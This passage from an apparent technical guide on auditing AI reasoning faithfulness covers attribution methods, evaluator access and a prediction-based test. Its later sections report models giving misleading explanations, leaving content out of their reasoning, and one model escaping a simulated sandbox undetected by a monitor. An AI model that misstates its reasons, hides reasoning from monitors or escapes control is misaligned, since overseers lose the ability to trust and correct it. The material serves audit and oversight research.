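| Generated text | Tests that edit the prompt, prediction-based tests, attributions from a stand-in model |
| Probabilities for text that the auditor supplies | CC-SHAP, leave-one-out and LIME on the audited model |
| Weights, or tools that read and change activations | Gradient methods, activation patching, attribution patching |

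CC-SHAP scores the same fixed text after every mask, so the auditor needs a service that reports probabilities for supplied text, not only for newly generated tokens. The auditor also needs the raw reasoning. Some developers show users only a summary, and scoring it would measure a text that the model never used to reach its answer.

If the auditor can see only the model's text output, they can estimate probabilities by generating many answers and counting how often each one appears. About 100 answers per version of the prompt give a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Leave-one-out with 40 passages would take 4,100 answers and 33 million tokens of reasoning per question, about 80 times as many operations as with direct access to probabilities. Unlike the masked runs, this method would measure each passage's total effect, including its effect through the reasoning.

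### Access for outside evaluators in late 2026

Outside evaluators have gained deeper access over the past year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of models and letting several organizations read the raw reasoning. OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning.

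Anthropic went further in October and announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. "Employee-like access" could cover every method in the table, but the phrase doesn't specify any of them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have.

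In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their access varies with the assessment and can include model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code, and training and evaluation data. Access to a checkpoint does not always include access to its weights. For METR, OpenAI mentions "sampling" checkpoints from its largest reinforcement learning run, which would let METR generate text but not compute gradients.

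Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks, its staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and run some of their own tools. OpenAI pays for the compute and decides on requests for more access. The terms do not mention token probabilities, activations or gradients. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

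Goodfire's assignment is the clearest case of access to internals. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to analyze those internals, mainly to help OpenAI's staff monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

An auditor who wants to use attribution should ask the developer for specific functions before the work starts, such as scoring a supplied text, masking chosen tokens, and reading gradients at the input. The developer can provide all of these through an internal tool without handing over the weights.

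### Testing whether explanations help predict behavior

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, developed a test that needs only text and works on closed models. They quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which states that the company had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. Their test starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases:

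1. The audited model answers a question and explains its answer. It might predict, for example, whether a patient has heart disease.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another language model, the predictor, guesses how the audited model will answer the second case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
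4. The audited model answers the second case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, using five predictors. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contained information specific to the model that other capable models could not infer from the case.

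Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

Rates of misleading explanations do not distinguish between models that are close together. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 5.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Scores rose steadily with size across the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models, so results from small models do not reliably predict results from large ones.

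This test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers, while attribution estimates what influenced the answer already given. Suppose a model refuses loans because of an applicant's postcode but cites low income. If income and postcode usually change together in the test cases, the explanation will improve the observer's predictions even though income had no influence. An attribution that separates the two could reveal the problem. An accurate explanation can also score zero if it contains only what the observer had already assumed.

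For the hypothetical model, the prediction test would need two generated answers per pair, or only 1,000 answers for 500 pairs. It is the most practical option for an auditor with text access. However, Mayne and colleagues used short descriptions with two possible answers, so their results may not apply to long agent tasks.

### When the reasoning is not written down

A self-consistency score or a prediction test evaluates only the explanation the model wrote, and that text may cover less and less of the model's work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

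The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested reached only about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The researchers tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

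Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. In the least protected simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering the monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of trials in which it refused.

If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of work without showing it, its written reasoning could be accurate, draw on the same passages as the answer, and still omit the step that determined the answer. Activation patching could show that some component had a large effect on the answer that the written reasoning does not account for. It would not identify the missing step, because it measures only the size of the effect. The auditor would need other interpretability methods or further experiments for that.

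An auditor could decide where to make internal measurements by first running the Early Answering test, which takes one forward pass per cut. The written reasoning matters least on questions where cutting it short barely changes the answer, so the auditor could use exact patching on those first.

### What an audit report should disclose

Readers of an audit need enough detail to judge whether a proxy's ranking would survive a change of method. The report should state:

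- which decision the score supports, and whether that decision depends on a ranking of models, outputs or components
- the exact formula for the proxy and the reference, including the baseline, the size of the parts, the number of runs per part, and whether the output is a probability or its logarithm
- which version of the model produced the scores, and whether the auditor used raw reasoning, a summary or a stand-in model
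- the agreement between proxy and reference on each audited model, with an interval. In the hypothetical audit, a correlation of 0.62 across the random 100 questions would have a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.73
- how the auditor chose the questions for the reference score, and what acceptance rule they set beforehand
- the largest model on which anyone has tested the proxy, if the auditor could not test it on this one
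- whether the developer used the proxy, or a similar score, to train or select the model.

An auditor ranking models should also report the difference in their offsets, because a high correlation within each model does not rule out a reversed ranking.

The audit report should also describe limits on access. Transluce plans to publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It also plans to document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard. Its agreement bars it from publishing results for internal-only models, so a public ranking could leave out the developer's strongest model. The report should make this clear.

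Redactions can also remove the evidence readers need to check a proxy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and includes a table of what they could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. A proxy's agreement figures are the most important evidence to keep public. If the developer redacts them, the audit report should state that readers cannot verify the ranking.
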